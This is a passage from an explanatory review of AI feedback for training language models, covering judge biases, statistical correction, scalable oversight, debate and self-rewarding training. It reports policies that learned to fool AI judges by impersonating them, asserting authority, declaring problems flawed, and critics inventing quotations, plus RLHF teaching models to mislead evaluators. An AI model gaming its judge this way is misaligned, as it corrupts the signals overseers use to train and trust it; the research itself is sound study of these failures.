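An AI judge may also prefer the style of its own answers, or of models trained on them. This error would be systematic, because style is a property of the answer and a reward model can learn it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges evaluating models that had been trained partly on output from the judge itself or a related model.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to imitate each set of answers, so each of the three teachers had one Mistral student and one Qwen student. The students answered questions from two standard benchmarks, and the teachers judged which student's answers were better.

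The researchers' leakage score compares the two teachers' ratings of the same student. If GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gave that student 40%, the score for that student would be 20%, because 60% is a fifth above the 50% average. The researchers then average the scores of the two teachers' students. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the result was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no bias against each other's students, but this may be because they share preferences, which the score cannot detect.

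Li and colleagues also checked GPT-4 against human labels, using pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the related answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. Changing the prompt did not help. Adjusting the judge's output with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

All these figures come from students that imitated a teacher's answers, which is not how RLAIF works. In a test closer to RLAIF, the researchers trained Mistral on answers written by people, then had it write two answers to each prompt. GPT-4o or Gemini marked the better one, and the researchers trained Mistral on those preference labels with DPO. The leakage score fell to 5.2%, so the students learned some of the judge's preferences from its labels, but far less than from imitating its answers. This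 is the only bias discussed here that researchers measured in a model trained on AI preference labels, and they tested it with only one pair of judges.

When asked to identify their students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing, so they did not seem to be recognising them. However, a small classifier could tell the three teachers' students apart 82% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of the teacher. Style and formatting accounted for much of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

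Panickssery and colleagues (2024), cited by Li and colleagues, found that AI judges can recognise their own answers and tend to prefer them. That finding is about judging alone, and self-preference need not ruin training. In Lee and colleagues' direct RLAIF experiment, a model improved by grading its own answers. The danger is greater when an AI judge also carries out the final evaluation, because higher scores can then reflect the judge's preferences rather than an improvement.

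### Human labels are biased too

Human labels also contain systematic errors. Lee and colleagues' human evaluators favoured longer summaries, and the workers in Anthropic's early harmlessness studies probably rewarded evasive answers. SummEval's crowdworkers tended to give a summary similar scores for all four qualities, which is known as the halo effect. The average correlation between qualities was 0.54 for the crowdworkers and 0.44 for the experts. Narayanan found that this effect was far too small to explain the disagreement between the two groups.

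An advantage of employing many workers is that their individual biases partly cancel out, whereas a single AI judge applies the same biases to every pair. Biases that most workers share don't cancel out, and neither do the effects of a bad instruction. A developer can also test an AI judge by swapping the order of every pair, or rewriting every answer in another style, and running the judge again, which would be slow and expensive with people.

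### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

If a judge's errors are systematic, a developer can estimate them from a small set of human labels and subtract them. Survey statisticians have used this method for decades. Suppose judge B labels 10,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in 75% of them. Judge B and people then both label another 500 pairs, and the judge picks the longer answer in 75% of them while people pick it in 50%. The judge's bias is about 25 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is that people would pick the longer answer in 50% of the 10,000 pairs.

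Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this correction to the training loss. Their main method, debiased DPO, minimises:

average loss on the AI-labelled pairs − average over the human-labelled pairs of w × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

The bracket is zero when the human and AI labels agree, and when they differ, the correction offsets the effect the AI label would have had on the policy. Adding the human labels to the AI ones without this correction would reduce the bias but not remove it.

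The weight w is needed because the human-labelled answers may come from an older dataset, written by a different model than the AI-labelled answers. The weight is the probability that the newer model would write both answers in a pair, divided by the probability that the older model would. If the newer model is twice as likely to write each answer, the pair counts four times. In practice the researchers estimate the weights with a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart.

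The mathematical guarantees depend on several assumptions. The human labels must represent the preferences the developer wants, since the method treats any disagreement with them as the judge's error. Both datasets must use the same kinds of prompt, and the human-labelled answers must cover the range of answers the newer model writes. For example, if people labelled no answers containing code, the method could not detect the judge's errors on code. Debiased DPO also assumes that each answer has a single underlying score and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other.

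How much the AI labels add depends on how often the judge is wrong. In the example above, the 500 human labels alone would estimate the share of longer answers preferred to within about 4.4 percentage points. Adding the 10,000 labels from judge B, with the correction, only narrows the margin to 3.9 points. If the judge had disagreed with people on only 5% of pairs, the margin would have been about 2 points. In Xia and colleagues' error bound for debiased DPO, the part that comes from the human sample also shrinks as disagreement falls.

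Their experiments used judges that were wrong far more often. The researchers deliberately biased the judges towards longer summaries in one task and, in dialogue, towards answers the judge would probably have written. The judges agreed with the target labels on only 63% of summaries and 67% of dialogue pairs. The target labels in both tasks also came from an AI model, Claude Haiku 5.5, rather than from people. By default, 20% of the training pairs had target labels.

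| Training method | Summaries: win rate | Dialogue: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on mixed labels, uncorrected | 71.8% | 57.0% |
| Debiased DPO | 74.6% | 59.7% |
| DPO on target labels only | 81.6% | 64.5% |

The win rates measure how often Haiku preferred a model's output to the dataset's reference answer. The correction closed between a quarter and a third of the gap on summaries and slightly more on dialogue. The gains were smaller when the evaluator was a GPT model not used in training, at 2.2 points on summaries and 1.6 on dialogue. The dialogue gain is within the margin of error, and the margins do not account for differences between training runs. When only 5% of the pairs had target labels, debiased DPO still beat the uncorrected version on summaries, by 2.4 points with Haiku as the evaluator but only 0.4 with GPT.

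Xia and colleagues also tested the same kind of correction in a method that directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the starting model's. A version that gives the target labels extra weight raised the summary win rate from 65.6% to 75.8%, compared with 78.3% for training on target labels alone. But the extra weight also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the correction may not account for all of the improvement.

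These results show that the correction can work when the bias is known and the target is another AI model. It still has to be tested whether the correction works as well with real human labels. It also matters which pairs people label. RLTHF, described earlier, sends people the pairs that the AI judge has most likely got wrong. This is a sensible way to fix individual labels, but estimating the judge's bias from those pairs would exaggerate the bias unless the developer corrected for how the pairs were chosen.

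## Can AI feedback supervise models that people cannot check?

A developer needs accurate human labels to correct a biased AI judge, but people may be unable to provide them for a very long proof, a large program or a plan for new research. The argument for using AI feedback on such work has three premises: AI feedback matches human feedback where people can judge, the match extends to work they cannot judge, and the supervising model stays aligned with what people want. AI feedback does not always match human feedback even where people can judge. In the TASTE tests, the best AI judge did little better than chance on research proposals.

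Bai and colleagues required that the supervisor remain "aligned with our intended goals and constraints", and that its capability "scale proportionally with the capabilities of the actor". They wanted to keep people involved, and their long-term aim was to make human supervision "as efficacious as possible" by replacing many quick labels with a small amount of careful oversight. They also warned that the approach automates more decisions and may obscure how a system reaches them.

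### Why human ratings cannot settle the question

One AI judge might accept a mathematical proof if it is valid, and another if a capable reader would find it convincing. On short proofs that people can check line by line, invalid arguments do not convince them, so both judges give the same verdicts and agree with people equally often. On proofs too difficult for people to check, the judges' verdicts differ. Human evaluators can then go only by what convinces them, so they side with the second judge, even though it is wrong, and they would also prefer the policy it trained.

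We would therefore expect a high agreement rate or win rate on easy work from either judge. People are open to this kind of persuasion too. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators.

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Researchers in this field work around this problem by using tasks with known answers. They hide the answers from the judge and from training, and use them only to measure the result. A weak AI judge stands in for people, and the stronger model being trained stands in for a future model whose work people cannot reliably judge.

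### Policies that learn to fool the judge

Bai and colleagues saw a mild case of reward hacking in 2022 when they trained their constitutional models for too long. The models scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. The researchers could see this fault by reading the replies, but an error in a difficult calculation is much harder to notice.

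In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied such errors on problems similar to those in a demanding American school mathematics competition. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers left unchanged. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out test problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share of verdicts that accepted it.

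The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, and a developer without the correct answers would have seen only the reward. The policy had learned to add comments impersonating the judge, to write in an authoritative tone, and to declare problems flawed. The impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

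In this experiment the judge scored one solution at a time, as in Lee and colleagues' direct RLAIF. Kenton and colleagues also had it compare pairs of solutions, as is usual in RLAIF. The policy then learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge often chose a solution for reasons other than its correctness.

This can happen even when the judge is as strong as the policy. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers, and learn from the resulting preferences with DPO. The required answer format left little room for reasoning, so the model solved only 21% of the test problems. Training raised the share of its answers that it accepted from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy afterwards was 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the model did not become noticeably more lenient in judging its answers.

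Using a different judge would not have solved the problem. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in training, accepted 57% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. For Llama 3.1 8B, which is from another model family, the rate rose from 48% to 57%. The policy had learned to make errors that language models in general tend to accept.

How far a judge can overrate a policy depends on how often the policy is wrong. Write A for the policy's accuracy, F for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M for the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's acceptance rate then exceeds the true accuracy by

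(1 − A) × F − A × M,

which can never be more than 1 − A. In Zhou's main experiment the ceiling was about 80 percentage points and the gap reached 74. When the model could reason at length, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 points. The exposure is greatest on problems that the policy usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where a developer most needs a reliable judge.

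Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether a larger judge prevents the problem, using small Qwen2.5 policies and similar mathematics problems. With a judge three times its size, a half-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to 100%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy's accuracy stayed at 33% and acceptance rose from 47% to 58%. This larger judge also accepted a solution from a somewhat bigger policy that was correct until it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

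Better judges were harder to fool, but a bigger lead over the policy did not reliably help. A policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge six times its size reached Wang's threshold for fooling the judge 3.5 times sooner than a policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter judge five times its size. With only 12 pairings of policy and judge, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from that of its lead. The training also had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, which probably made exploitation easier. Still, the results suggest that Bai and colleagues' condition on capability is too weak, because a supervisor that keeps pace with the policy may still make enough mistakes for the policy to exploit.

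Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. On a sample of 128 problems, this cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted from 72% to about 1%. If a judge works independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its rate of false acceptances cannot exceed its own error rate. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems on its own, which put the limit at 7%.

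A judge that could solve only 20% of the problems would have a ceiling of 80%, which offers little protection. On programming tasks, having the smallest judge answer first made it slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Answering first is a good safeguard when the judge can do the task, but scalable oversight is needed for tasks it cannot do.

### Adding a critic

Debate is meant to help in that harder case by having a stronger model point out flaws that a weaker judge can confirm but would not have found alone. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the policy model writes a solution and then, as a critic, argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both before deciding whether to accept the solution. If it accepts the solution in three quarters of its verdicts, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

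With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up as training continued, instead of collapsing. Training with the true answers as the reward, which gives a rough upper limit, reached 77.3%. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between plain RLAIF and training on true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

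The stability matters more than the modest two-point gain, because a developer without the answers could not tell when plain RLAIF had peaked and would probably train past that point.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words, which stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. They think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

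The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic now often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver was allowed to reply to the critic, accuracy returned nearly to the level of the ordinary debate, even though the solver used capital letters and accusations. A debate can apparently improve the final answers even when much of the argument is poor.

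Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic improves a judge's verdicts, but did not train any model on those verdicts. They tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the critic helped in three. In one of those three, the judge was Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, so attempting a puzzle before judging the answer would have been of little use. A critic based on Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the judge's score by 14 points on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally.

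In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check for both conditions before relying on a critic. Where a single critique helped, more rounds of argument produced no measurable further improvement.

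All of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. Kenton and colleagues warn that a weak judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when a question involves values or has no agreed answer.

### When each generation judges the next

The judges in these experiments made mistakes, but nobody had given them goals that conflicted with the researchers'. In some runs, Kenton and colleagues told the policy to give wrong answers but gave the judge its usual instructions. They found that training for the judge's approval overrode the policy's instruction, though they call this a relatively mild test. A judge with bad goals could reward the behaviour that training is supposed to remove.

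Supervisors' values could also drift if each generation of models judges the next. The idea of a chain of AI supervisors is older than RLAIF. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of scalable oversight, traces it to a 2018 proposal by Leike and colleagues for recursive reward modelling, in which reward models help train stronger systems that then help train better reward models.

A simple formula illustrates how errors might build up. Let e(t) be the judge's systematic error in generation t, in percentage points, and suppose that

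e(t+1) = a × e(t) + b.

Here a is the fraction of the error that passes to the next generation, and b is the new error that each round adds. In an invented example, the error starts at zero and b is 2 points. If a is 0.5, the error goes to 2, 3 and 3.5 points and settles at 4, where each round removes as much as it adds. If a is 1.1, the error reaches about 32 points after ten rounds and keeps growing. Halving b would halve both figures, but the error levels off only if a is below 1. Nobody has measured a for a chain of AI judges.

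*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the next overseer if that step succeeds. The chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step, so five steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 59% of the time. The researchers estimated these chances from games in which one model tries to get past another's supervision. They then chose the number of steps that gave the chain its best chance of success for a final system 400 Elo points above the first overseer, a gap at which the stronger player normally wins about ten games in eleven. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games. The rates were lower still for stronger final systems.

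In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's traits grow when each new model is trained on its predecessor's output. "Idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further. They started with models given traits such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for people. When each round of supervised fine-tuning started again from the original model, the traits mostly persisted or faded. When the training material in this setup was free-form documents, a trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, the researchers' threshold for growth, in only 12 of 270 trials.

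Trait growth under supervised fine-tuning was also fragile. For superstitious optimism, adding two examples at the start turned growth into decay, and none of ten reruns with new random seeds reproduced the original rise, compared with five of ten for sycophancy. Models whose traits grew often became incoherent, and one ended up writing almost only lucky emojis.

Preference training produced different results. In each round, Roe and colleagues used DPO to train the model to prefer the previous model's answers to the original model's. When they kept training the same model, its traits grew reliably over a wide range of settings, and its answers often stayed fairly coherent. When they restarted from the original model each round, the traits grew in only one setting, and that growth stopped after the second round.

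Roe and colleagues used small datasets and only 12 test questions for each trait. They also fixed these preferences by design, and no AI judge chose between the answers. The experiment therefore shows what happens if feedback keeps favouring a trait, but not whether an AI judge would keep favouring it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites some evidence that one might. In work by Xu and colleagues, models' preference for their own output grew as they trained on their own judgements.

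Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found a similar advantage in restarting. In each of four rounds, they collected new preference labels on the latest policy's answers and trained a new reward model. Reward hacking became less severe over the rounds, especially when they kept all the earlier labels and restarted from the SFT baseline. Policies that continued from the previous round did not recover once they had learned to exploit the reward model. But the new labels in every round came from outside the loop, from a large fixed reward model standing in for people. Work that people cannot check lacks this outside source of correction.

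### Can a model supervise itself?

In the extreme case, a model learns only from its own judgement. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical account of why repeated training of this kind can be stable. Their reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to it, so the model learns to favour answers it was already likely to give.

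Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%. If the reward and the penalty for changing the model have equal weight, the ideal update squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. Three such updates raise the probability of the favoured answer to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, whether or not it is right.

Fu and colleagues' main theorem concerns the share of prompts on which the model is still unsure after T rounds with n examples each. "Unsure" means that it gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this share is at most

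1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

The number κ₀ is large if the starting model gives its top answers low probabilities. Its effect shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so a model that starts this way can come to give its top answers high probabilities. The remaining error shrinks as the number of examples grows.

The theorem assumes that the model being trained can represent the ideal result of each update. It also assumes that, on every prompt and in every round, the top answer's probability is at least c and exceeds the runner-up's by a margin set by γ. These conditions are demanding for long answers. If a model assigns 90% probability to each of 100 tokens, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.003%, so c would be tiny and the guarantee would require very many examples.

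Fu and colleagues' theorem is about the model's confidence in its own top answer, not whether that answer is true or what people would want, although they describe the process as self-correction. Becoming more confident helps if the model usually favours the right answer, which may be what happened when Lee and colleagues' model improved by grading its own dialogue, a gain that human evaluators confirmed. But if the favoured answer is wrong, the same training makes the model surer of its mistake. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) identifies the most consequential open question about such methods as whether a model that trains its own checker escapes the circularity of learning from its own judgments or "merely relocates it".
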